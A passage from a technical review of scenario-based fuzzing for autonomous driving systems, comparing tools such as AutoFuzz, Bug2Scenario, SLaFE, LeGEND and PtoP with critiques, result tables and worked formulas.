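The weather, lighting and road surface differ mainly because of how DeepScenario's developers set up the search. They used two kinds of weather and two times of day in equal proportions, and made the road wet whenever it rained. The collision types are more informative about the simulated traffic. Sideswipes were twice as common as in reality, and there were 106 collisions with pedestrians, compared with one in the real reports.

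DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the number of conditions was small because computing time was limited. The simulator also lacked snow, wind and many unusual road conditions, such as roadworks.

The real figures aren't a neutral standard either. It rained on about 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, but only 5% of the collisions happened in rain. Companies may have driven less in bad weather, and the reports don't include how much they drove in each condition. The record has grown since then, and *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, by Alam, Zhang and colleagues, analyses 970 reports.

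Seeds don't need to match the real proportions. A tester may want more rain and more pedestrians than a robotaxi usually meets, because failures in those conditions could be serious. The missing values are a bigger problem. About 9% of the real collisions happened under cloud or in fog, and 3% happened on roads with an obstruction, roadworks, a narrowed carriageway or holes. DeepScenario could not produce any of these conditions, however long the search ran.

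Song and colleagues also measured the distance between individual collisions and concluded that the simulated ones were similar to real ones. But the measure uses only the same five attributes, so two rear-end collisions on a dry road in clear daylight count as identical if nothing else was unusual, even if one happened at walking pace and the other at 60 km/h.

### When a good test finds nothing

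Even a realistic and dangerous scenario may be of little use for a different driving system. Hauer and colleagues show this with a motorway scenario in which the ego vehicle changes lanes behind another car and must keep a safe distance. Five values can vary: the speeds of both cars (80 to 130 km/h), the other car's starting position and starting time, and the moment the ego vehicle begins the manoeuvre.

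Hauer and colleagues tested three versions of one driving system:

- **System A** plans to stay half a second behind the other car, or 12.5 metres at 90 km/h. This is too close.
- **System B** corrects this by planning for 1.2 seconds, or 30 metres at the same speed.
- **System C** is the same as B, but adjusts its speed more gently for comfort. It therefore slows down too late.

For each system, a genetic algorithm used 400 simulations to search for the hardest scenario. Hauer and colleagues then ran each of the three resulting scenarios on all three systems. The table shows how many metres the ego vehicle had to spare before it violated the safe distance, with negative numbers for violations.

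| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest scenario for A | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest scenario for B | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| Hardest scenario for C | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

System A has the worst fault of the three, but a tester with only the scenarios for B and C would not find it. In the scenario that makes C fail, system A has 20 metres to spare. The three systems differ in only two settings, so the problem is likely to be greater between systems that differ more, such as Apollo and Autoware.

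More complicated scenarios can fail to test the manoeuvre. Suppose the ego vehicle has to change lanes into a gap between two cars and comes too close to one of them, so the developers make it more cautious. When they repeat the test, the ego vehicle calculates that the gap is too small and stays in its lane. The test passes, but the ego vehicle may still come too close when it does change lanes.

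Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample shows only that reuse can fail, not that it usually does. The table also includes a case where reuse would have succeeded. If the developers had built the systems in the order A, B, C, the old scenarios for A and B would both have caught the new fault in C.

### Whether mutation solves the problem

Hauer and colleagues recommend reusing only the general situation and its ranges of values, and searching those ranges again for each new system. A fuzzer does something similar when it mutates an old seed, because it evaluates each new scenario by how the current system drives.

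A fuzzer that tests system A might start from the hardest scenario for C. If it can change all five values, it can reach the scenario that makes A fail. It can use the remaining distance to check whether it is getting closer.

However, the fuzzer may not be able to change the value that matters. DriveFuzz, for instance, never changes the ego vehicle's mission. If the new system doesn't perform the manoeuvre at all, the score may not help guide the search. Hauer and colleagues assign an infinitely bad score to every scenario without a lane change, so a fuzzer that uses this score and starts from such scenarios can only find a lane change by chance. The search may also take long, since 400 simulations at DriveFuzz's 150 seconds per run would take almost 17 hours.

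Mutation therefore answers the objection only when the fuzzer can change the right values and has enough time. The SCTrans experiment is somewhat encouraging, because the same 50 seeds led to collisions in two very different systems. But Dai and colleagues did not choose those seeds for being hard for a particular system, so they did not test the case Hauer and colleagues worry about.

### Bug2Scenario: variations on a known failure

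All the seeds so far are meant to help find new failures, but Bug2Scenario's are meant to reproduce known ones. Unlike DriveFuzz, whose dry run discards missions that fail, Bug2Scenario starts from a scenario in which an ADS has already failed. It then produces variations that should fail for the same reason. Developers can run these as regression tests after each software change to see whether an old bug is still there.

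A single failing scenario makes a poor regression test. If a car hits a van parked across its lane, a small software change might make the car arrive slightly later or further to the left and miss the van by chance. A set of variations with different positions, speeds and weather is harder to pass by luck.

Cao and colleagues describe the method in five steps:

1. A language model examines the scenario and the record of the drive, and proposes an explanation of the failure.
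2. Bug2Scenario turns this into a pattern with four parts: the objects involved, how they interact, the visible failure, and the conditions that every variation must keep. In the example of the van, one condition is that the van must still block the planned route.
3. The language model suggests variations in general terms, such as a different vehicle or heavier rain.
4. Fixed rules convert each suggestion into exact coordinates and settings. They also check that the file is complete, the actors are in possible places and the mission is feasible.
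5. Autoware drives the scenario in CARLA, and people decide from the video and the data whether the failure has the same cause.

The last step is necessary because an oracle reports only what happened, not why. In one example, the original failure was a collision with a vehicle in the car's path. A language model given only the scenario and the word "collision" produced a variation in which Autoware ran a red light. An oracle reported a violation, but the bug was different from the one behind the original collision. Oracle records can also be wrong. Cao and colleagues checked 169 failures from DriveFuzz by hand and found that 13 had the wrong failure type recorded.

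### How often the cause survives

The evaluation used 30 of these failures and six language models. In the baseline, the same models received only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure. Each method produced 180 variations, one for each combination of failure and model. Two doctoral students helped assess the results under a shared protocol.

Bug2Scenario clearly preserved the cause in 65 variations (36.1%), compared with 53 (29.4%) for the baseline, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.104). If borderline cases count, the figures are 99 and 80, and the difference is significant (p = 0.011). However, the test probably overstates the significance because it treats the 180 pairs as independent. They come from only 30 failures, and variations of the same failure tend to have the same result.

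The results also depend heavily on the type of failure. The table shows how often each method clearly preserved the cause. Some failures belong to more than one type.

| Type of failure | Original failures | Bug2Scenario | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 12 | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| Running a red light | 18 | 39.8% | 29.6% |
| Leaving the lane | 18 | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| Getting stuck | 6 | 38.9% | 25.0% |

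Bug2Scenario did slightly worse than the baseline on collisions. Its better result on red lights may be partly because red-light violations are easy to repeat. Autoware has trouble recognising traffic lights in CARLA, as tests with other fuzzers also showed, so almost any route past a red light might produce a violation. A collision requires two vehicles to be in the same place at the same time, and small changes can prevent it.

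For nine of the 30 failures, none of the six models had clearly preserved the cause in the first round. Cao and colleagues gave one model the earlier results and ran it for up to four more rounds. It produced 132 further variations and succeeded for three of the nine failures, all within the first two of these rounds. More attempts don't help much when the cause is unclear. All nine failures involved more than one type of violation, and in some cases the records of the original failure contradicted each other.

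These success rates can't be compared with those of a fuzzer. If a variation exposed a new bug, DriveFuzz would count the bug as a discovery, but Bug2Scenario would reject the variation because the failure was different. The variations would also make poor seeds for finding new bugs, because many of them would just reproduce the known one.

Bug2Scenario reduces the problem that Hauer and colleagues describe, since a changed system has to pass several variations instead of one. Part of the problem remains because Cao and colleagues selected the variations based on how the old version of Autoware drove and did not try them on a changed version. If a more cautious Autoware passes them all, the bug may be gone, or the car may no longer get into the situations that trigger it. To find out which, developers would have to keep the pattern and search for new variations with the updated software.

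## AutoFuzz and language models: seeds generated from rules and text

A tester can also generate seeds from a description of what a scenario may contain. AutoFuzz uses a formal grammar for this description. More recent tools give a language model ordinary text, such as a traffic law or a crash report. A grammar reliably excludes values outside its limits, but someone has to set those limits for each kind of scenario. Using a language model saves much of that work, but the model may misread the text.

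### A grammar for driving scenarios

Other programs control a simulator through its interface, a set of commands such as "place this pedestrian at this point". Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, turned CARLA's commands into a grammar for AutoFuzz. The grammar lists the fields of a scenario, and the tester can add a range for each field and constraints that link several fields. Each constraint sets an upper limit on a weighted sum of those fields.

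The tester also fixes the map and the ego vehicle's mission, so AutoFuzz varies only the weather, the road's grip and the other objects and actors. In one of its test situations, the ego vehicle turns right behind a car that slows down or stops, with a pedestrian nearby. This situation has 26 fields. Here is a shortened grammar for it, with the original ranges and one constraint added for illustration:

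```
scenario   ::= background, pedestrian, lead_car
background ::= friction [0.7, 0.9], weather {0, 1, ..., 14}
pedestrian ::= trigger_distance [10, 50], target_speed [0, 4]
lead_car   ::= initial_speed [2, 5], target_speed [0, 2]

constraint: 1 × lead_car.target_speed − 0.5 × lead_car.initial_speed ≤ 0
```

Distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second. The pedestrian starts walking when the ego vehicle comes within the trigger distance. The constraint makes the lead car lose at least half its speed.

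| Field | Accepted scenario | Rejected scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weather | 3 | 3 |
| Pedestrian's trigger distance | 20 | 20 |
| Pedestrian's target speed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lead car's initial speed | 4 | 3 |
| Lead car's target speed | 1.5 | 2 |
| Left side of the constraint | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |

Every value in the rejected scenario is within its range, but the lead car loses only a third of its speed. AutoFuzz would draw new values, and report an error if it still couldn't satisfy the constraint after a set number of attempts.

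A grammar like this helps ensure that a scenario loads and, if the ranges are sensible, is physically possible, but it doesn't guarantee a fair test. The constraints are linear, so a tester can require a minimum gap between two cars but can't exactly express a stopping distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

Zhong and colleagues address fairness differently, by checking that each system can complete the mission without other traffic and by ignoring collisions in which the ego vehicle had stopped to avoid the crash.

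### How the neural network picks seeds

AutoFuzz first runs 500 scenarios from a genetic algorithm to collect training data. At about 40 seconds per run, this takes five and a half hours on one simulator. After that, it works in generations:

1. The genetic algorithm produces more candidates than AutoFuzz will run. AutoFuzz drops those that closely resemble a known violation.
2. AutoFuzz trains a small neural network on all the results so far. The network takes a scenario's field values and estimates how likely the scenario is to cause a new violation.
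3. AutoFuzz ranks the candidates by this estimate and keeps the best.
4. If the network is not confident about one of these, AutoFuzz adjusts its fields in small steps, each in the direction that raises the estimate.
5. The simulator runs the scenarios, and the results become training data for the next generation.

Unlike ScenarioFuzz's graph network, which learns from several driving systems together, this one learns only from the system under test.

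If step 4 breaks a constraint, AutoFuzz replaces the adjustment with a similar one that satisfies it. To save effort, AutoFuzz checks only the adjustment, not the adjusted scenario. Zhong and colleagues argue that if the old scenario and the adjustment both satisfy a linear constraint, their sum does too. But this holds in general only when the limit is zero or negative. For example, if two cars' speeds may add up to at most 10, a scenario with a total of 8 and an adjustment of 4 both pass, but the adjusted scenario has a total of 12.

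Violations can be hard to find because they may lie between safe scenarios. In one example of the right turn, the ego vehicle hit the pedestrian when the lead car drove at 3 m/s but not when it drove at 2 or 4 m/s. At 4 m/s, the lead car moved out of the way sooner, so the ego vehicle detected the pedestrian in time. With the lead car at 2 m/s, the ego vehicle was moving slowly enough to stop. AV-Fuzzer missed this collision because its search got stuck on crashes with the lead car.

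### What counts as a unique violation

AutoFuzz treats two violations of the same type as different if at least 10% of their variable fields differ. Numerical values count as different if they are at least half the field's range apart, while any difference is enough for a field such as colour.

With 26 fields, three differences are enough for two crashes to count as separate unique violations. Two otherwise identical crashes would therefore count separately if the weather and the lead car's model and colour differed. The total also depends heavily on the thresholds. When Zhong and colleagues tried nine combinations, AutoFuzz's count over 300 runs ranged from zero to 175.

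AutoFuzz was tested on four systems. The first, lbc, is an end-to-end system that drives from camera images. Two others are simple rule-based controllers that receive the exact positions of all objects. The fourth is Apollo 6.0, run in SVL. In 700 runs of the right turn on each of the first three systems, AutoFuzz found 575 unique violations for lbc and 80 and 70 for the rule-based controllers.

The main comparison covered five situations. The table shows AutoFuzz's average number of unique violations:

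| Situation | System | Fields | Violation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning right behind a slowing car | lbc | 26 | Collision | 512 |
| Turning left at a junction without signals | lbc | 26 | Leaving the road or lane | 672 |
| Crossing a junction without signals | lbc | 47 | Leaving the road or lane | 400 |
| Changing lanes | lbc | 26 | Collision | 147 |
| Turning left at a junction with signals | Apollo | 11 | Collision | 76 |

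The baselines for lbc were AV-Fuzzer and three versions of another genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, which use a decision tree or neural networks to choose scenarios. AutoFuzz found 10–39% more unique violations than the best baseline in each situation. In 240 runs on Apollo, AutoFuzz found 76 unique violations, the best version of NSGA-II found 51, and AV-Fuzzer found 16.

The measure favors AutoFuzz, which discards near-duplicates before running them. Only 10–24% of AV-Fuzzer's violations on lbc were unique. The NSGA-II version that also removes duplicates is a fairer comparison, and AutoFuzz also beat it.

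AutoFuzz found more unique violations than the NSGA-II baselines with three different starting sets. It found 99 more when all started from 500 random scenarios, 139 more with 100 scenarios from a genetic algorithm, and 121 more with 1,000 such scenarios.

A retraining experiment suggests that most of lbc's collisions were avoidable. Zhong and colleagues took 200 collision scenarios from each of four situations and had a rule-based controller drive half of them. The controller apparently completed 266 of these 400 scenarios safely. After they retrained lbc on the successful drives, it passed 333 of the 400 scenarios they had held back.

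### Practitioners on AutoFuzz

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented AutoFuzz and 16 other research methods to 21 practitioners at a large car company. The practitioners found AutoFuzz promising but could not readily use it. Many of their scenarios are drive logs, which they can't fully search or alter, and their infrastructure does not yet support large-scale arbitrary simulation.

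A log might record where the lead car was at each moment, but it has no "target speed" field for a fuzzer to change. The company would first have to convert its logs into editable scenarios, much as SCTrans does with public recordings. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods like AutoFuzz.

Their main concern across all 17 methods was realism. They generally preferred methods that learn from real traffic or limit what the search can generate. They also valued the calculated boundary tests of Li, Sifakis and colleagues, because differences between systems are clearest near the limit of what is safe. This feedback all comes from one company and was brief for each method.

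### From a traffic law to a seed

AutoFuzz's developers had to design each test situation by hand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, hand much of this work to a language model. Their tool, SLaFE, turns a traffic law into a seed in which the ego vehicle is likely to break that law:

1. A language model reads the law and describes the moment of violation as a scene graph, a structured list of the road users and objects involved, their states, and the forbidden action.
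2. A second model converts the scene graph into five fields: what the ego vehicle intends to do, where the violation happens, what states the road users must be in, the ego vehicle's position relative to a reference point, and what the map must contain.
3. Ordinary software turns the fields into a scenario. It chooses a route through the place of the violation, sets the traffic lights and adds the required road users.

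Here is a simplified example:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Law | Vehicles may not pass a crosswalk while a pedestrian is at it |
| Scene graph | Ego vehicle moving over the crosswalk; pedestrian at the crosswalk; ego vehicle fails to wait |
| Five fields | Drive on; crosswalk; pedestrian walking; on the crosswalk; map must have a crosswalk |
| Seed | A route over a crosswalk in San Francisco, with a pedestrian walking across |

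The fuzzer then mutates the seed, guided by this score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{|R_D \cap R_T|}{|R_D|}$$

$R_D$ is the area the ego vehicle can reach from its current position and speed, and $R_T$ is the area where it would break the law. If the ego vehicle can reach 60 square metres and 15 of them are on the crosswalk, the score is 0.25. SLaFE raises the score by placing cars where the ego vehicle could otherwise drive lawfully, and by changing the speed of cars that keep it away from the forbidden area.

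This can make a test unfair, because at a score of 1 the ego vehicle would break the law anywhere it could reach. Liu and colleagues do not describe any check that a lawful option remains.

SLaFE also tests similar laws together. If a scenario made for one law scores well on another, SLaFE adds it to the other law's seeds too.

### Ten laws in under an hour

Liu and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on three Chinese and seven US rules. The rules cover traffic lights, overtaking, pedestrians, and parking near crosswalks and signs. Each method had three hours of computing time.

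| Method | Laws broken, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| SLaFE | 10 |
| VioHawk | 9 |
| ABLE | 3 |
| LawBreaker | 2 |
| AutoFuzz | 1 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 0 |
| DriveFuzz | 0 |

VioHawk, ABLE and LawBreaker are earlier tools for finding breaches of traffic law. SLaFE took about 51 minutes to find violations of all ten laws, and VioHawk took about 81 minutes to find violations of nine. The last three tools scored low partly because of their oracles. For instance, AV-Fuzzer's oracle would not detect a car parked too close to a stop sign.

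Every method started with ten seeds matched to the laws, and these seem to have come from SLaFE, so the result doesn't show that a language model writes better seeds than a person. Much of SLaFE's advantage came from sharing scenarios between laws. Without sharing, it found violations of nine laws and needed an average of 11.7 runs per law, compared with 5.5 for the full tool.

Two researchers also worked out the correct five fields for each law and compared them with the model's output. The way of prompting made a large difference:

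| Prompting | Laws converted correctly, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Straight from law to fields, one prompt | 7 |
| Scene graph and fields in the same prompt | 1 |
| Scene graph first, then all fields in one prompt | 3 |
| Scene graph first, then a separate prompt for each field | 10 |

The scene graph made the conversion less accurate unless each field had its own prompt. Liu and colleagues did not try separate prompts without a scene graph, so the scene graph may not be necessary. Ten laws are too few to estimate the error rate reliably.

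Even the best method had problems in its first stage. Ten reviewers gave lower ratings to the states of the road users than to the description of the violation. Where a law left details open, the model sometimes added irrelevant road users or gave road users the wrong state. SLaFE limits these values to fixed lists, but it has no automatic step that finds and repairs such errors.

### LeGEND: an earlier step from crash reports

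*LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already divided the work between two language models, but it used US crash reports as its source. The first model reduces a report to each vehicle's initial action and a series of interactions between pairs of vehicles. A program checks the format, for example that each interaction involves exactly two vehicles, and has the model try again if the format is wrong. The second model converts the result into a list of starting states and manoeuvres with ranges of values.

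The model's ranges can be invalid. For two cars in the same lane, it might generate starting positions of 0–5 metres and 5–10 metres, which would let the cars overlap. LeGEND therefore uses the model's ranges only if they are valid and more precise than the defaults.

LeGEND then gives the ADS control of the vehicle that did least to cause the crash, so that the others still create the danger. In one report, a car changing lanes hits a second car, which swerves into a third. Apollo takes over the third car.

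LeGEND used 20 reports as seeds and searched the ranges with a genetic algorithm. Tang and colleagues compared it with three other methods on Apollo 7.0, with 1,400 runs each:

| Method | Scenarios with a collision | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| LeGEND | 96 | 11 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 297 | 4 |
| Random traffic | 64 | 2 |
| LeGEND with one model and no intermediate step | 28 | 2 |

AV-Fuzzer found three times as many collisions but fewer types. It used only one road with a fixed number of vehicles, while the 20 reports included straight and curved roads with different numbers of vehicles. The comparison is therefore a poor test of the search methods, but it suggests that varied seeds lead to varied collisions.

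The last row is more informative about the language models, because both versions of LeGEND used the same reports. Tang and colleagues examined nine reports that led to a new type of collision only in the full version. For seven of them, the direct conversion had misrepresented how the vehicles interacted by leaving out manoeuvres, putting them in the wrong order or giving them unsuitable ranges.

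SLaFE can test a wider range of behaviour than LeGEND, although its ten laws can't be compared directly with LeGEND's eleven types of collision. LeGEND covers only crashes between vehicles on straight and curved roads, while SLaFE also covers junctions, pedestrians and illegal parking. However, crash reports describe what the other vehicles did. Laws often don't, so the model has to invent it.

### Scenarios that run but mean something else

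A generated scenario may fail to load, or it may load but not match the text. Suppose the text says a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. If the model puts the pedestrian in front of the van, in full view, the scenario runs without errors but tests a much easier case.

*David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Xu in which a small, specially trained model generated scripts in Scenic, a programming language for describing driving scenes. Of these scripts, 99.9% compiled, meaning they contained no language errors, but only 58.7% of those that compiled produced a valid simulation in CARLA.

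*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes a script piece by piece from a description. In a test on 123 descriptions from vehicle regulations, crash data and a CARLA benchmark, 76.4% of the tool's scripts compiled, compared with 16.3% when a model wrote the whole script at once with the help of retrieved examples. The two methods scored 58.2% and 10.9%, respectively, on a second measure, framework accuracy.

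*Text2Scenario* (2025) distinguishes two causes of script failure. Some scripts can't be read because the model chose a component the tool has no code for. Others stop while running because settings that are acceptable individually contradict each other. Human experts succeeded more often, since they could test and revise their scripts for as long as they liked.

None of this shows whether a running scenario matches its text. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) measured this in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* by comparing a model's output with scenario descriptions that people prepared from the same crash reports. The model's weather and road fields were always correct, the vehicles' movements were correct 98% of the time, and the traffic violation was correct 97% of the time.

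These results are very good, but the format is simple. Its published grammar lists only cars and trucks as vehicles, and positions such as "in front" or "left". It has no field for distance, so a model can't get one wrong. Small error rates also add up. If a scenario had ten independent fields, each correct 98% of the time, about 18% of scenarios would contain at least one error. Bug2Scenario's variations, which also had to preserve the cause of a failure, clearly succeeded only about a third of the time.

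In a survey of professionals described in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 76% of responses called generated scenarios inaccurate because they broke physical laws or were illogical. That figure doesn't measure how many scenarios were inaccurate. Many of the measured rates come from models such as GPT-4o mini, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so errors have probably become rarer.

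### Checks and repair

Language errors are easy to detect. *TrafficAlign* (2026) describes a tool that sends the error message back to the model and asks for a correction. The tool then separately checks for missing or invalid content.

Errors of meaning are harder to detect because the tool has to check its output against the source. Safa and colleagues have the model compare each field with the crash report and sketch, and revise anything the evidence doesn't support. This can catch a wrong lane count, which *LeGEND*'s format check would miss, but the model may misread the sketch again.

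Some tools rely less on the language model. In *PlannerForge* (2026), the model fills in fields such as city, road types and traffic density, and conventional software generates the traffic. If the model omits a value or gives an invalid one, the tool uses a default.

Defaults make scenarios more likely to run, but they can hide a tool's misreading of the description. Gao and colleagues' tool uses a clear noon in the CARLA map Town05 when it is not confident about the weather or the map. If it fails to recognise a description of fog, the scenario will run in sunshine without an error message. A tool could reduce this risk by listing every default it used, so a person can check those fields first.

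*ScenicRules* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn collision reports into Scenic programs. Each program took about 30 seconds to generate and typically needed only minor corrections by hand.

### Do language models repeat well-known scenarios?

A language model's training data probably includes many published test scenarios, so the model may reproduce familiar ones, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian crossing. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

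Some of the methods encourage repetition. Gao and colleagues' tool gives the model the three most similar pieces of code from a database of official Scenic examples. This helps the model write in Scenic but may make new scenarios resemble old ones. SLaFE produced only four types of seed for its ten laws, although similar laws can reasonably share a seed.

A common way of scoring scripts also rewards similarity. Bauerfeind and colleagues compared 13 models and found that edit similarity agreed best with the judgement of 11 experts. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn a generated script into a reference script:

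$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of changes}}{\text{length of the longer script}}$$

A valid but original solution can score badly. Conversely, a 400-character script that puts a car on the wrong side would still score about 0.99 if the only error were "right" instead of "left", because that takes just four character changes.

A direct test would be to ask a model for several hundred scenarios without giving it a source text, and measure how closely they resemble published collections and each other. Repeating the test with a different crash report or law in each prompt would show how much variety the source adds.

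## PtoP: seeds spread apart and steered toward danger

Generated scenarios get much of their variety from the text behind them, whereas PtoP gets it from geometry. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool picks a starting scene far from all earlier ones, then moves some of the actors to places that a learned model rates as more dangerous. One of the paper's comparisons, which changes only the seeds, suggests that spreading them apart helps, but there is much less evidence that steering them toward danger does.

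### How many starting scenes there are

A PtoP seed has two parts. One gives the ego vehicle's starting position, heading and goal, which is the farthest valid waypoint within 200 metres along that heading. The other gives each actor's type, position and heading.

CARLA's Town04 has 372 spawn points, which are predefined positions where a vehicle can start. The ego vehicle can take any of them, the next car any of the remaining 371, and so on. With five other cars, the number of ordered placements is

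$$372 \times 371 \times 370 \times 369 \times 368 \times 367 \approx 2.545 \times 10^{15}$$

PtoP takes six hours for 400 runs, or 54 seconds per run. At that speed, one simulator would need more than four billion years to try every placement. This estimate includes scenes that differ only because identical cars have swapped places. If all five other cars are interchangeable, there are 120 times fewer scenes, but trying them all would still take about 36 million years. Headings, pedestrians and cyclists add many more scenes.

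### Why a genetic search narrows

Random sampling covers such a space evenly but very thinly, so many fuzzers use a genetic algorithm to concentrate on promising scenes. This can go too far. Suppose one scenario in a population of 20 has a cyclist swerving in front of the ego vehicle, and it scores far better than the rest. After a few generations, most of the population may descend from it. The search then finds many collisions with swerving cyclists, but it has lost the scenarios that might have led to other failures. (AV-Fuzzer restarts its search for much the same reason.)

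*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) argues more generally that algorithms that optimise several scores at once can miss most failures. These algorithms look for the best trade-offs, which are scenarios that no other scenario beats on one score without being worse on another. Suppose a drive fails if the car passes a pedestrian both too closely and too fast. On a chart of distance against speed, the failures fill an area, but the best trade-offs form only a line along its edge, so a search that converges on the line leaves most of the area untested.

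Sorokin and colleagues tested how well search methods cover failures in an automated valet parking system when a pedestrian crosses the car's path. They varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian set off. They ran a grid of scenarios to locate the failures, then measured how close each search method had come to every failure on the grid. The genetic algorithm NSGA-II covered the failures no better than random testing under any of three definitions of failure. Extra mechanisms for diversity narrowed the gap but did not put NSGA-II ahead.

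A search that concentrates on diversity may find fewer violations (*BehAVExplor* (2023)). *BehAVExplor*, a fuzzer that looks for varied behaviour by the ego vehicle, therefore has to balance diversity against finding violations. PtoP handles these two aims in separate steps.

### Choosing a seed far from the others

The first step uses adaptive random testing. PtoP generates several candidate seeds at random and measures each one's distance to the nearest seed it has already executed. It runs the candidate for which this distance is greatest. If *T* is the set of executed seeds and *C* the set of candidates, the choice is

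$$c^* = \arg\max_{c \in C} \left( \min_{t \in T} \text{dist}(c, t) \right)$$

Suppose a seed is a single number between 0 and 1. PtoP has already executed 0.1 and 0.9, and the candidates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Candidate | Distance to 0.1 | Distance to 0.9 | Distance to the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The candidate at 0.5 is chosen. A real seed with 20 actors contains at least 60 numbers, since each actor has two coordinates and a heading, but the calculation is the same.

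Chen, Leung and Mak introduced the method for ordinary software in *Adaptive Random Testing* (2004). (Chen also helped develop PtoP.) They reasoned that inputs that cause failures often lie together in strips or blocks. For example, a program might check whether x + y is greater than 3 when it should check whether it is greater than 4. If x and y range from 0 to 10, the program goes wrong only in a diagonal strip that covers 3.5% of the inputs. After a test at (2.2, 2.2) has passed, another at (2.1, 2.1) will probably pass too, so it is better to test somewhere else. On 12 small numerical programs, the method needed 1% to 52% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

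Later researchers disputed its value. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults. They found that computing all the distances made the method highly inefficient, and that it was only slightly better than random testing for a fixed number of tests. Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, replied that studies of artificial faults are not credible evidence. That objection also applies to the original experiment, whose 12 programs contained planted errors.

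With ten candidates at a time, 400 runs require about 800,000 distance calculations, which take very little time compared with six hours of driving simulation.

Doubts about the benefit are stronger. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) reports that most simulations of the method used four or fewer input dimensions. With 60 or more, random seeds tend to be roughly equally far apart, so the farthest candidate may not be much farther away than the rest. Failures are also far more common here than in the numerical programs. If 20% of random scenarios end in a violation, a tester finds the first after five runs on average, so spreading the seeds apart can save only a few runs.

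The original method, by Chen and colleagues, stopped at the first failure, so it moved away only from tests that had passed. PtoP continues after a violation and also avoids the area around failing seeds. This should make the failures more varied, but there is no obvious reason for it to make them more frequent.

### Learning which positions are dangerous

To steer actors toward danger, PtoP first estimates how dangerous each starting position is. It uses a small learned model, called the hazard model, which takes five numbers for each actor: how far ahead of the ego vehicle it is, how far to the side, the cosine and sine of the difference in heading, and how much it overlaps the ego vehicle's lane. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1.

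Collisions are too rare to provide enough training data, so PtoP also learns from near misses. After each run, it finds the moment when an actor came closest to the ego vehicle and examines five frames around it. Three values, each between 0 and 1, describe the encounter. One rises as the distance shrinks, one depends on the headings, and one rises with the speed at which the two approach each other. PtoP combines them into a training score:

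$$y = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{5} (1 - s_{\text{dist}})(1 - s_{\text{head}})(1 - s_{\text{close}})$$

The score rises quickly. If the three values are 0.1, 0 and 0.2 in every frame, the product for one frame is 0.72. Over five frames it shrinks to 0.19, so the training score is 0.81.

The paper contradicts itself about the headings. Liang and colleagues write that the heading value increases when the two headings are aligned, but their formula is

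$$s_{\text{head}} = \frac{1 - \cos \Delta\psi}{2}$$

where Δψ is the difference between the headings. This gives 0 for a car going the same way, 0.5 for one crossing at a right angle and 1 for one coming the opposite way. The formula is the more sensible version, since oncoming traffic closes the gap faster. But a value of 1 makes the whole product zero, so an oncoming car would get the maximum danger score at any distance, even if it passed safely in its own lane. (The version in the text would do the same for every car heading exactly the ego vehicle's way.) PtoP may rescale the values in a way that prevents this.

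PtoP's model learns quickly because each run provides up to 20 examples, one per actor, whereas ScenarioFuzz's prediction model needed thousands of earlier tests. But the input to PtoP's model covers only one actor at a time, without the road layout or the other actors, so the model can't learn that a cyclist is dangerous only when a car behind forces the cyclist to move over.

### Steering actors with particles

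PtoP then adjusts the chosen seed with Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD). Liu and Wang (2016) developed this statistical method to approximate a probability distribution with a set of points, called particles. The particles move toward regions of high probability but also push each other apart, so they don't all end up in the same place.

In PtoP, each particle is one actor's starting position and heading relative to the ego vehicle. The tool selects the five actors with the highest hazard scores and repeatedly moves each with a velocity

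$$v_i = \frac{\tau}{N} \sum_{j} K_{ij}\, g_j + \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{j} \frac{\partial K_{ij}}{\partial x_j}$$

$$K_{ij} = e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / h}$$

Here *N* is the number of particles and $g_j$ is the gradient of the hazard model at particle *j*, the direction in which predicted danger rises fastest. The kernel $K_{ij}$ is 1 when two particles are in the same place and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth *h* sets how far a particle's influence reaches, the temperature τ sets the strength of attraction to danger, and β sets the strength of repulsion.

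As an example, two particles lie on a line at 0.4 and 0.6, with *h* = 0.04, both gradients equal to 1, τ = 1 and β = 0.5. The kernel value between them is exp(−0.2²/0.04) = exp(−1), or about 0.37.

| | Particle at 0.4 | Particle at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull from its own gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pull from the other's gradient | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Repulsion | −1.84 | 1.84 |
| Velocity (half the sum) | −0.24 | 1.60 |

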